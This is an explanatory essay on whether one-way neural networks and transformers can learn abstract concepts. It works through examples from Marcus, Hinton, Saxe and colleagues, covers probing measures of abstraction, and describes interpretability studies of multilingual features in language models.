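*The Algebraic Mind* (2001), by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, gives a simple example of a network failing to learn a general rule from its training. A network with one input unit and one output unit per digit is trained to copy binary numbers, but sees only even ones, such as 0100, 1010 and 1110. People who see these examples expect 1111 to give 1111, but the network tends to answer 1110.

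The reason is easiest to see in a network with a single layer. Output j is

y(j) = f(w(j,1) x(1) + … + w(j,4) x(4) + b(j))

where f squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. After each example, training adjusts every weight by

change in w(j,i) = η × (t(j) − y(j)) × x(i)

Here t(j) is the correct digit and η is a small step size. Even binary numbers end in 0, so x(4) is 0 in every example, and the weights from the last input never change from their random starting values. The correct last output is also always 0, so training keeps lowering b(4) and the last output unit learns to stay off. When the network is given an odd number, the final 1 passes through an untrained weight to an output unit that has been trained to stay off.

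The network has learned to copy the other three digits, but that doesn't help because each output unit has its own weights. Extra layers don't help either, because the weights leading out of the last input still never change and the last output unit still learns only to produce 0.

The failure depends on several design choices, starting with the use of 0 for an inactive digit. If the inputs are −1 and 1 instead, each example raises the weight from the last input to the last output by the same amount as it lowers b(4). When the last input switches to 1, these two changes cancel out. If the other digits are balanced, the output then stays near 0.5, midway between 0 and 1, instead of giving the wrong answer.

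Having separate weights for each digit matters more. If all four digits share one weight and one b, the network applies what it learns from the first three to the fourth and copies 1111 correctly. Marcus pointed out that a network with a single unit for the whole number can also generalise, because it only has to learn to multiply by one. His criticism applies to networks that spread a variable over several units with independent weights.

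Transformers share weights across positions, so a transformer that reads each digit as a token is less prone to this problem. It could still learn from the position markers that the last digit is always 0. The problem can also occur with tokens that never appear in training, because their input vectors are untrained and the model learns never to output them.

"Copy the number" and "copy three digits, then write 0" both fit every training example, so the data don't determine which rule is right. The behavior of Marcus's network is consistent with those examples, but the network lacks the human preference for the more general rule.

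A good internal format does not by itself prevent such failures. McCoy and colleagues cite networks whose training data included "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence, and which often made mistakes when it was the object. They suggest that a network may develop role-and-filler codes only for combinations in its training data. The letter networks were almost certainly trained on every letter in every position, so their success doesn't answer Marcus's argument.

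### Lists and trees

In *What do Language Models Model?*, the philosopher Klein (2025) makes an argument about format that applies specifically to transformers. He defines a format by the operations it allows and what those operations leave unchanged. A set has no order, a list has a single order, and what he calls "supralinear" formats, such as trees and graphs, have more structure than a list.

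He starts from the premise, taken from cognitive science, that people need supralinear formats to process language. His sources include the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1956 argument that purely linear models cannot capture syntax. He adds that a transformer's weights stay the same during a pass, so its work on a particular text has to happen in the residual stream. The question is then what format the residual stream has.

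In a language model, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, which gives the positions an order. Klein therefore concludes that the residual stream is at least a list. Without this restriction, and without position markers, attention and the MLP blocks would treat the positions as an unordered collection, so shuffling the input tokens would shuffle the outputs in the same way.

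He then argues that it is only a list, because building a tree means attaching later words to earlier structure. "Fish" is a verb in "To fish, you need a rod" and a noun in "To fish, you are a giant". As with "bank" in "The bank eroded", the vectors at "fish" can't reflect the later words that settle its meaning. He infers that transformers model their training text by working out the successive states of a simple machine that could have produced it, and that they don't process language as people do.

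The most disputable premise is that no later position can hold the whole tree. Klein admits that his argument is not decisive here, but sees no obvious way for a transformer to do it. Smolensky's method offers one, since the roles can be places in a tree and a fixed matrix multiplication can then extract a branch. A vector of limited size can't hold arbitrarily large trees, but people have limits too, and struggle to understand sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved".

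The restriction on earlier positions is also not unique to transformers. A recurrent network that reads from left to right has the same state after "fish" in both sentences. A human listener can't know the meaning at that moment either and has to work it out later. The important question is how much structure the later state can hold.

Evidence from language models is mixed. McCoy and colleagues examined the vectors at the full stops of sentences in seven models and found that roles based on word order fitted them better than roles based on grammar, which supports Klein. But they also edited the activity of OpenAI's GPT-OSS while it was changing sentences into the passive or the present tense. The edits usually had the predicted effect when they preserved the grammatical structure, but usually failed when they preserved only word order. This is hard to explain if the model has only a list.

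Even if Klein is right, his conclusion is mainly about grammar. The items in a list can be abstract, so a transformer limited to lists could still represent "France" or "the first item".

### Symbols as a description of the problem

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, recast the debate using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between computational and algorithmic levels of explanation. The computational level describes the problem a mind solves and the ideal solution, while the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the mind uses. Similarly, one can explain bird flight by aerodynamics or by how feathers and muscles work.

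They think symbolic systems such as grammar and logic are useful for describing the problem, because they specify what a competent speaker or reasoner has to get right. But they argue that the traditional evidence no longer shows that people use symbols to solve it. People combine ideas, produce novel sentences and learn quickly, but neural networks now do similar things. For example, about 67% of the sentences written by GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had a syntactic structure found in no sentence of its training data.

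Griffiths and colleagues concede that new architectures alone did not solve the problem, since networks trained on perfectly systematic data can still generalise unsystematically. Meta-learning has helped more. It trains a network on many small tasks that each require generalising from a few examples, which gives the network practice at choosing the kind of rule people would choose. Marcus's network lacked a preference for such rules. People are not perfectly systematic either. Their beliefs about the world distort their judgements of whether an argument is valid, and language models show the same bias.

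The comparison has limits. Language models learn from trillions of words, while a person needs perhaps 10 to 100 million. The models also learn from language, computer code and mathematics, which are already symbolic systems, so the structure may come from the data.

Behaviour alone cannot show whether a network works without symbols or has built its own. McCoy and colleagues favour an intermediate view, that networks approximate symbol systems. Their edits to GPT-OSS worked about 90% of the time on average, which they take to mean that the symbolic structure affects the model's behaviour but is imprecise. The researchers also had to choose the roles in advance, so some edits may have failed because those roles were slightly wrong.

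### What to look for inside a network

Geiger and colleagues give a test for whether a network implements an algorithm. Researchers need to map the network's activity to the algorithm's variables, and changing the activity must have the same effect as changing the corresponding variables. For "John loves the girl", they could change the activity that represents the lover from John to someone else. The model's answer to "Who loves the girl?" should then change, but its answer to "Whom does John's rival love?", which the text gives separately, should stay the same. The mapping has to be reasonably simple, because a loose enough mapping can match almost any system to almost any algorithm.

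The result would be most convincing if the edit also worked for fillers that never filled that role in training. It would show that a feed-forward network can have variables. It would also give some support to the idea that abstract thought needs them, since the network would have developed them without being designed to. Researchers have already found some variable-like mechanisms in language models, such as attention heads that copy tokens largely regardless of their content.

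If a network had unrelated patterns for "John-as-lover" and "John-as-loved" and failed on new combinations, that would support the objection. The network would work like the phrase book that Fodor and Pylyshyn described. If a network handled new combinations reliably without using roles or fillers, that would be evidence against the claim that abstract thought needs symbols. This would be hard to establish, because researchers who found no roles might have looked for the wrong ones.

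## The argument that depth and training are enough

According to the arguments from loops and from symbols, an ordinary feed-forward network lacks a part that abstract thought needs. Other researchers think a network with enough layers and the right training will form abstractions without an extra part. To defend this view, they have to show that suitable networks exist, which is easier, and that training finds them.

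### What universal approximation guarantees

A theorem called universal approximation covers networks with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer between input and output:

N(x) = c(1) f(w(1)·x + b(1)) + … + c(m) f(w(m)·x + b(m))

Here w(k)·x is the weighted sum of the inputs that unit k receives, and c(k) is the weight on that unit's output. For any continuous function g on a closed, bounded set of inputs, and any tolerance above zero, a network with enough units has some choice of weights that keeps N(x) within that tolerance of g(x) for every x in the set. George Cybenko proved a version of this in 1989 for an S-shaped f, and later proofs cover ReLU.

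In a ReLU network with a single input, each unit can bend the graph at one point. For example, ReLU(x − 2) is flat until x reaches 2 and then rises, so adding it to a sum bends the graph at 2. Enough units can bend a straight line into any zigzag, and a zigzag with enough corners can follow any continuous curve.

A recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps also computes a function from its input to its output. If that function is continuous, a wide enough one-way network can match it on a bounded set of inputs. Loops may make the computation more efficient or easier to learn, but they aren't needed to match the function.

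The network may need an enormous number of units, though, and the theorem doesn't cover inputs outside the set. It also doesn't imply that training will find the right weights. For example, some setting of the weights in Marcus's digit-copying network copies all four digits, but training on even numbers doesn't lead to it.

The theorem also doesn't specify how the network computes its answer. To judge whether two words from a vocabulary of 1,000 are the same, a network could have one hidden unit for each of the 1,000 matching pairs. It would always be right about those words, but it would fail on any new word because it would be relying on a list of cases.

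### What depth adds

Extra layers can greatly reduce the amount of computation a task needs. A standard example is parity, which means determining whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Changing any one digit changes the answer, so the answer can't be determined from only part of the string.

A hidden layer can detect whether a binary string has an odd number of ones by using a separate unit for each such string, but this requires units for half of all strings. A better method adds up the digits and uses ReLU units to change the slope of the output at each whole number, so that the output zigzags between 0 and 1 as the count rises. This takes about one unit per digit.

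With more layers, the network can repeatedly fold the range of possible counts in half. Suppose s of 8 digits are ones. The distance between s and 4 is odd exactly when s is odd, but it ranges from 0 to 4. The next layer computes the distance between that result and 2, and the layer after that computes the distance between the new result and 1. If s is 5, the three results are 1, 1 and 0. If s is 6, they are 2, 0 and 1. A final 0 means s is odd, and a final 1 means it is even. Each distance takes two units, because |s − 4| = ReLU(s − 4) + ReLU(4 − s).

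| Method | Hidden units for 8 digits | Hidden units for 1,024 digits |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per odd string | 128 | 2^1023 |
| Counting in one layer | 8 | 1,024 |
| Folding over several layers | 6 | 20 |

Adding two units to the single counting layer lets the network handle two more digits, while adding two units as a new folding layer doubles the number of digits it can handle. Depth helps here because each layer reuses the previous layer's result. It may not help as much with "opposite" or "France" if those concepts lack a similar layered structure.

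Parity is also hard to learn. If the digits are random, any group that leaves out even one digit carries no information about the answer, so a network that uses only some of the digits does no better than guessing. Training works by small corrections, and on long strings almost nothing indicates which corrections would help. Many everyday concepts are easier in this respect. A network that can recognize animals can better guess whether something moves, even if it can't yet tell a bird from a fish.

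### Hinton's family trees

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described a way to train hidden layers. Back-propagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error in the output, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce that error. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) used the method to test whether a network could find useful concepts that nobody had given it.

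Hinton invented an English family and an Italian one, each with twelve people. The two trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Twelve relations, such as father, aunt and nephew, yield 104 facts. The network receives a person and a relation, such as "Colin" and "aunt", and has to activate the units for the right people, here Margaret and Jennifer.

The input has one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each relation. Only the units for the current person and relation are on, so Colin's input is no more similar to his sister's than to an elderly Italian's. The person units feed a group of six units, and the relation units feed another six. Both groups feed a layer of twelve, which feeds a layer of six, which feeds 24 output units, one per person. All the connections run from input towards output.

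Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts, going through them 1,500 times. He then looked at the weights from the 24 people to their six units. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The input contained none of this information. The network learned it because it helps predict the answers. For instance, a person's father is always one generation above them. Most of the six units did not encode nationality, so the network could use what it learned about one family for the other.

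None of the six person units encoded the person's sex, which is perhaps the first feature a human observer would have expected. This is probably because a relation such as "aunt" or "nephew" already determines the sex of the answer, so the sex of the person in the question doesn't help. One of the six relation units encoded the sex of the answer.

Hinton tested the network on the four facts he had held back, then repeated the procedure from different random weights. One network got all four right and the other got three. Simple associations between people would have favored wrong answers, because the network had never seen the correct pairs together in training. But this was eight trials in a miniature world with perfectly regular rules. Hinton also inferred what the units represented from their weights, and did not change their activity to see whether the answers changed as predicted.

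The network used separate units for Colin in a question and Colin in an answer, and nothing connected the two. Hinton recognised this problem and suggested translating both into a shared representation, but this network did not do so. Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint about "John-as-lover" and "John-as-loved" therefore applies to it. The network had learned the concept of a generation, but it had no single representation of a person that could fill either role.

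### Why broad distinctions come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, explained mathematically why training produces features like these. They studied a network with two tables of weights and no nonlinear function, so its output is W2 W1 x. The network can compute only what a single table of weights could, but it learns differently.

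In their example, the network receives an item (a canary, a salmon, an oak or a rose) and has to predict its properties. The version below has slightly more properties, which makes the arithmetic simpler.

| | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
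| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a suitable choice of units, this table is also the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. Singular value decomposition splits it into patterns, each linking a contrast between items to the properties that vary with it. Each pattern has a singular value, which measures its strength.

The singular values here follow from the number of properties the items share. Each item has three properties, shares two with the other item of its kind, and shares one with each item of the other kind. To contrast animals with plants, we weight each animal +1 and each plant −1. The weighted total is 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 for the canary and the salmon, and −3 for each plant. Each total is three times the item's original weight, so the singular value is √3, about 1.73. For canary against salmon, the canary's total is 3 − 2 = 1, so the singular value is 1. Oak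 against rose gives the same result. The pattern for what all four items have in common weights each +1, which gives a total of 7 and a singular value of √7, about 2.65.

Let a be the strength with which the two-layer network has learned a pattern, and b the strength in a network with a single table of weights. Both end up at the singular value s. They change during training according to

two layers: da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ

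one layer: db/dt = (s − b)/τ

where τ is a constant set by the learning rate and the number of examples. The extra a in the first equation appears because the correction to each layer is multiplied by the weights of the other. When both sets of weights are small, learning is slow. As they grow, they speed each other up, and this happens sooner for stronger patterns. If every pattern starts at 0.01, the times at which the network has half learned them are as follows.

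| Pattern | Singular value | Half learned, two layers | Half learned, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 2.65 | 1.05τ | 0.7τ |
| Animal or plant | 1.73 | 1.49τ | 0.7τ |
| Bird or fish, tree or flower | 1.00 | 2.30τ | 0.7τ |

The two-layer network therefore learns the broad distinction before the fine ones, while the one-layer network learns them all at once. In the two-layer network's hidden layer, the activity patterns for the canary and the salmon group together, apart from those for the plants, even though the four inputs have nothing in common. A category like this, which stays the same when appearances change, is the most modest grade of abstraction, and the network learns it only from the items' shared properties.

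The theory also predicts temporary mistakes during learning. In the example, the two-layer network's estimate that a salmon can fly rises to about 0.3 and then falls to zero. The network learns about animals in general before it learns to tell birds from fish, so for a while it partly extends the canary's ability to fly to the salmon. Children make similar mistakes, such as believing that worms have bones. The one-layer network's estimate never rises like this.

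Saxe and colleagues also worked out which categories a network of this kind can learn from noisy data. Suppose that a category has K members and L typical properties, in a world of N items and M properties. Each typical property occurs with probability p among the members, and with probability q otherwise. The network learns the category only if

(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × KL / √(NM) > 1

For example, a dataset might have 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.2. A category with 40 members and 40 typical properties would score about 1.26, so the network would learn it. This would explain why "dog" is easier to learn than "red thing that cannot swim", whose members have little else in common.

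But this network is linear, and a linear network cannot compute parity or tell whether two arbitrary items are the same. The theory therefore explains how categories form, but not how a network could compute relations such as sameness. Training also gave the network the correct list of properties for every item.

### Learning from prediction alone

A network can also find hidden structure without such a list. Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023), in *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, trained three-layer transformers to fill in missing squares on a board. Each board contained one or more objects, which were fixed arrangements of numbered tokens on a plain background. The same token could belong to several objects, so a single token often wasn't enough to identify its object, and training included no object labels. In the middle of the network, tokens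 from the same object came to have similar representations. When the researchers manipulated these representations, the network's reconstructions changed accordingly. This is stronger evidence than Hinton's weights, though the boards were artificial.

Language models learn from prediction too. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, analysed a table of the words that can follow each context. This table plays much the same role as the table of animals and plants. They proved that patterns with larger singular values are learned faster, assuming that the vector for each context can change freely, which is not true in a real transformer.

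In ordinary text, the strongest patterns may well be the broad ones. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. Words that are closer together in WordNet, such as "tree" and "plant", tend to appear together more often in text. They proved that if co-occurrence falls steadily with distance in WordNet, the strongest patterns separate broad branches and weaker ones separate smaller branches. They found this arrangement in Google's Gemma 2B, but also in word2vec, a much simpler method without a deep stack of layers. The arrangement alone is therefore not evidence that a model needs depth or has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

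In *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, Jones and McClelland (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on 92 sentences such as "robin can fly" to observe the order in which it learned. It first learned which words tend to follow "can" or "has", whatever the subject. It then separated plants from animals, trees from flowers, and finally oak from pine. For a while it increasingly expected the pine to have leaves, the same kind of mistake as expecting a salmon to fly. The attention head brought in information about the subject, and the MLP block had no significant role.

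Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, studied a larger model trained on ordinary text, using 450 snapshots of GPT-2 small taken during training. They compared verbs of giving with verbs of motion, which call for different nouns after "to the". People "give" things to the public but "go" to the airport. The model's predictions for the two classes diverged about 50 training steps before its predictions for verbs within either class began to differ. If the model had memorised verbs one by one and generalised later, differences within classes should have appeared first. For two other classes, both changes began together. In a baseline that only counted which words occurred with each verb, differences between individual verbs appeared before differences between classes. The result held in three training runs, but it concerns one small English model and rests on its predictions,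 not its internal activity.

*How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) reports results that seem to conflict with this. It tracked features in a model trained on English and Japanese. Features tied to particular tokens became common first, and features for groups of related meanings increased later. Links between the two languages also came late. The singular-value theory can accommodate both results, because in that theory the order of learning depends on how strong a pattern is in the data, not on how abstract it is. The link between an English word and its Japanese equivalent may be a weak pattern, since the two seldom appear in the same text. So the theory doesn't support a general rule that models learn abstractions first.

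### Buckner's empiricist case

Empiricist philosophers such as John Locke held that the mind forms abstract ideas from experience through a power of abstraction, but they struggled to explain how that power works. Locke described a general idea of a triangle that was all kinds of triangle and none of them, and George Berkeley replied that he could form no such idea. Rationalists concluded that experience was not enough to explain abstract ideas.

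Buckner (2018), in *Empiricism without Magic*, argues that deep convolutional networks, which process images, supply the missing mechanism. Some units in these networks detect combinations of simpler features, such as edges that meet at a corner. Others, called pooling units, pass on the strongest response from a small region, so that the exact position of the corner matters less. Repeating the two operations gradually removes differences in position, size and angle while preserving the differences between categories. Buckner calls this "transformational abstraction". On this account, the general idea of a triangle is the ability to turn images of very different triangles into similar internal patterns, rather than a single picture of all triangles at once.

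This is a good account of how a feed-forward network could abstract from experience. But transformers have no pooling units, so how they discard differences in appearance needs a separate explanation. Buckner's later book also relies on more than depth. According to *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a commentary on the book, he defends a "domain general modular architecture", which divides the work among several parts.

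Edmund Husserl raised an older objection to empiricist theories of abstraction in his *Logical Investigations*. To get the idea of red by noticing what red things share, a person has to compare them by colour and not by shape or size. But that seems to require an idea of colour already. If the idea of colour also comes from noticing similarities, the same problem arises.

In a trained network, errors help determine which similarities matter. Hinton's network learned to sort people by generation without first having the concept of a generation, because weights that sorted them this way reduced its errors. Saxe and colleagues make a related point about categories. Their network learns a category's members and its typical properties together, even though learning either seems to require already knowing the other.

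That answers the charge of circularity but leaves open where the concepts come from. Image networks often learn from labels such as "dog", which people chose using concepts they already had. Language models learn from text written by people with those concepts. Learning from such data shows that a network can acquire abstractions, but it is weaker evidence that a network could acquire them from raw experience alone.

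Another objection draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine. He thought that a thinker needs ways to express identity and to talk about "some" and "all" in order to represent one dog as opposed to two, or the same dog as yesterday. Recognising that a scene looks doglike is a different ability. Transformational abstraction explains how a network recognises similar things, but not how it keeps track of individuals.

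### Aaronson on what nobody had to build

Aaronson also treats models' abilities as products of general training. He argues that nobody had to build self-reference into language models, and compares them to computers and formal logic. Engineers don't design a computer around self-reference, but any general-purpose computer can run a program on its own code. Likewise, standard set theory can prove theorems about itself although nobody added that ability. He thinks language models can talk about themselves because they learned to talk about everything else in their training text. In his view, the idea that succeeded was that intelligence is largely prediction, and that good prediction comes from finding compact descriptions. Hinton's network fits this view well, since it had to describe 24 people with six units.

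One reader replied that Hofstadter was explaining consciousness, not intelligence. If that is right, he didn't make the mistake, but the reply doesn't support the case against feed-forward networks.

A follower of Hofstadter could also say that strange loops emerge during training. Aaronson anticipates this, and asks whether anyone who hadn't grown up with Hofstadter's book would find it a useful way to think about language models. That is a fair challenge, but it doesn't show that no such loop exists. One-way wiring rules out a physical loop within one pass, but it doesn't rule out a loop in Hofstadter's more abstract sense, such as a model's representation of itself affecting what it does.

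The loop could also run through the text that the model writes and then reads. Aaronson doesn't count this as self-reference, and calls it "just dynamical feedback". But people like Lunt think feedback is necessary whether or not it involves a self, so Aaronson's argument doesn't address theirs.

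## Whether internal features track concepts or surface form

If one-way processing could only pick out low-level features, every layer of a transformer would track surface form, such as particular words and their order. No layer would have a pattern for "small" that also appears when the text contains "petit" or "小". If depth and training are enough to produce abstract features, some layers should have such a pattern. This is the weakest form of abstraction, and researchers can look for it directly.

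An ordinary probe isn't enough, because one trained on English and French words together could learn a separate rule for each language.

### A stricter test

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, used a measure called cross-condition generalization performance, which avoids this problem. They trained a probe to read a property under one condition, then tested it under a condition it wasn't trained on.

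Suppose a layer has only two units, and we record their activity for four words. The table shows three ways the activity could be arranged.

| Arrangement | small | large | petit | grand | Accuracy on French after training on English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared direction | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) | 100% |
| Unrelated directions | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (3, 3) | (3, 1) | 50% |
| Reversed direction | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 2) | (0, 2) | 0% |

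The English words have the same coordinates in every row. The simplest probe trained on them puts its boundary halfway between the two, so it classifies a word as "large" whenever the first coordinate is above 1. This rule also works for French if the two languages share a direction. If their directions are unrelated, the probe classifies both French words as large and gets one of them right, which is no better than chance.

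Yet a probe trained on all four words in the second row would make no mistakes, because the first number minus the second is 0 for both words meaning "small" and 2 for both words meaning "large". The information about size is there, but anything a later layer had learned about size from English alone would not carry over to French.

In the third row, the English rule misclassifies both French words. The layer has an axis for size in each language, but the two point in opposite directions. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) interprets below-chance scores the same way.

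Bernardi and colleagues also compare the directions themselves. The step from "small" to "large" is (2, 0) in English and (2, 0), (0, −2) or (−2, 0) in French, depending on the row. The cosine similarity between the English and French steps is therefore 1, 0 or −1, respectively. A high value usually means a probe will transfer.

They applied these measures to monkeys that had to work out which of two hidden rules was in force. Just after an image appeared, a probe could read the current rule from one part of the prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but the cross-condition score was at chance. In the interval before the image, the cross-condition score was lower on trials where the monkey then made a mistake, while ordinary probe accuracy did not change significantly. This suggests that the format of the information matters for behaviour, although the evidence is only a correlation.

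They also trained a feed-forward network with two hidden layers on images of the handwritten digits 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was above 4. Eight digits can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Ordinary probes could read all of these splits, including arbitrary ones, almost perfectly from the last hidden layer. Only the two splits that the network had learned to report passed the cross-condition test.

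This network had no loops, and it grouped images by something other than their shape, since a 1 and a 3 don't look alike. But its training included the correct answers for both properties. The experiment shows that one-way processing can put a property into an abstract format when the training signal specifies that property.

### How abstraction builds up over layers

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, work out mathematically when training leads to a shared direction, with an approach similar to the earlier analysis of why deep linear networks learn broad distinctions first. They consider data with two properties, such as shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). Their abstraction score, α, is the cosine similarity between the circle-to-square direction for red objects and the circle-to-square direction for blue objects.

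The differences between the four kinds of object have three components. One depends on shape and another on colour. The third depends on the combination, and separates red squares and blue circles from the other two kinds. Only this third component can make the red and blue shape directions differ. If ν is its strength divided by the strength of the shape component, then

α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

Their main theorem covers linear networks with one hidden layer. It states that training ends with a ν in the hidden layer equal to the geometric mean of the ν in the inputs and the ν in the targets (the correct outputs). The size of the initial weights affects how abstract the layer becomes along the way, but not where it ends up. With L hidden layers, and some further assumptions, layer ℓ ends up with

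ν(ℓ) = ν(inputs)^(1 − ℓ/(L+1)) × ν(targets)^(ℓ/(L+1))

For example, if ν is 0.64 in the inputs and 0.04 in the targets, it halves at every step through a network with three hidden layers.

| | Inputs | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ν | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| α | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

A network with only one hidden layer would stop at 0.72. The score also predicts how well a probe transfers. If it learns shape from red objects, its error rate on blue ones is roughly

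Φ(−αd / 2σ)

Here d is the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, σ is the spread of the blue objects along the probe's direction, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. The formula assumes that the probe's boundary is moved to the midpoint of the blue objects. If d is four times σ, raising α from 0.22 to 0.85 cuts the error rate from about 33% to about 4%.

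This theory explains how one-way layers could build an abstraction gradually, but abstraction rises with depth only if the targets are more abstract than the inputs. If the targets are less abstract, each layer reduces abstraction. A language model's targets are individual tokens in a particular language, so the theory does not guarantee that its last layers will be its most abstract.

Yang and colleagues also proved that, in very wide networks with one hidden layer, ReLU and an S-shaped alternative never increase a positive abstraction score and generally reduce it. They tested this on Google's Gemma 4 E2B, using 18 "bilingual concepts", each with 80 word pairs such as "water" and "agua". When they replaced the nonlinear function in the last MLP block with a linear one, the abstraction score rose for all 18 concepts, from 0.207 to 0.242 on average. The average accuracy of probes trained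 on half of the pairs and tested on the rest also rose, from 94.4% to 95.3%, although it fell slightly for French and Spanish.

The name "bilingual concept" is a little misleading, because the property tested is a word's language. The test measures whether the step from English to Spanish is the same for "water" as for "dog". If it were, the four words would form a parallelogram, and the step from "water" to "dog" would also match the step from "agua" to "perro", so the test has some bearing on meaning. A score of 0.2 means the steps are far from identical. The probes probably do well anyway because they learn from 40 pairs, and much of what is peculiar to each word cancels out.

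The improvement was small, and it concerns what a probe can read rather than what the model writes.

The theory also led Yang and colleagues to expect more abstraction in later brain areas. They compared recordings from two visual areas in macaques, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which comes later. The monkeys had seen boats, tables, fruits and animals, which can be sorted by whether they are natural and whether they have limbs (counting table legs). The abstraction score was higher in IT by about 0.68 for both properties. Transfer accuracy rose from 37% in V4 to 60% in IT for limbs, and from 39% to 66% for naturalness.

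The V4 scores were below 50%, as in the example's reversed arrangement. Even in IT, the probes were far from perfect. The pattern fits the idea that abstraction increases along a processing hierarchy, but the brain has feedback connections, so the result is not evidence that one-way flow is enough for abstraction.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

The search for concepts inside trained networks started with single neurons. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. The link between words and things also caused mistakes, such as when CLIP classified an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly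 and colleagues at Anthropic looked for features in Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs a layer's activity from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers amplified it, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Later, Sofroniew and colleagues found representations of 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that affect its behaviour, as Henry recounts in *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026). Other researchers have traced how features work together to produce an answer.

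In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the features inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute for the model's MLP blocks, with 30 million features in place of the original neurons. For a given prompt, they could then trace which features activated which others on the way to the answer. These traces gave them hypotheses about the original model, which they tested by changing that model's internal activity.

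The model was given a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and had to answer with its next token. Traces of its computation were similar in all three languages. Early features at the word "small", "petit" or "小" represented small size, and middle-layer features at the end of the prompt indicated that the answer should be an antonym. Together, these two groups of features activated features for largeness. Separate features, which responded to signs of the language such as the style of the quotation marks, led the model to choose the word for "large" in the language of the prompt.

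The researchers then replaced one component at a time.

| Features replaced | Where | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Antonym" with "synonym" | Middle layers, end of the prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| "Small" with "hot" | Early features, at the word "small" | An antonym of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| One language with another | First few layers, end of the prompt | An antonym of "small" in the new language |

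In the first two experiments, the replacement features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. The synonym features had to be set to six times their usual strength, which is unnatural. But general disruption would be unlikely to produce a correct synonym in three languages, and the switch to synonyms happened at about the same strength in each.

This is strong evidence against the claim that every abstract concept needs feedback loops. The same internal features represent "small" across words with no common form, and changing those features changes the answer as predicted, all in one forward pass. It also counts against Lunt's suspicion that networks just store separate patterns for separate settings. However, Lunt's example was a principle that applies in both psychology and software testing, and translations of a common adjective are an easier case.

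Sharing across languages is also incomplete. Of the 27 features that Lindsey and colleagues labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified traces. English has a special status. The features for largeness connect more directly to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages, which depend more on additional language-specific features.

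The antonym features seem to work partly by changing which tokens attention heads attend to, and the method's traces don't capture this step. Lindsey and colleagues say they get a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes. These cases show that a one-way network can work like this, but not how often it does.

Other studies have found a similar separation of language from meaning. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) identifies a small set of features in the final layers that encode the language of the text, and changing them makes a model answer in a different language. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* finds that one process tracks the intended language while another represents meaning. *The Same but Different* reports evidence that models use the same circuit for English and Chinese grammar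 where the two languages work the same way.

However, languages can share part of a circuit without the model performing equally well in all of them. *Bridging the Language Gap*, by Sun, Huang and colleagues, starts from the observation that models can answer a question in English that requires several facts, yet fail on the same question in another language. A model might have a concept that works across languages but be unable to access it reliably from some of them.

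### Which layers hold the concepts

To measure how common shared features are, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku paragraphs on many topics, along with French and Chinese translations. For each layer, they divided the number of features active on both versions by the number active on either. Compared with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs, the overlap between translations was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. Shared names or numerals can't easily explain the higher overlap in the middle, because they should also produce overlap in the first layers. Haiku's features overlapped more than a smaller model's, especially between English and Chinese.

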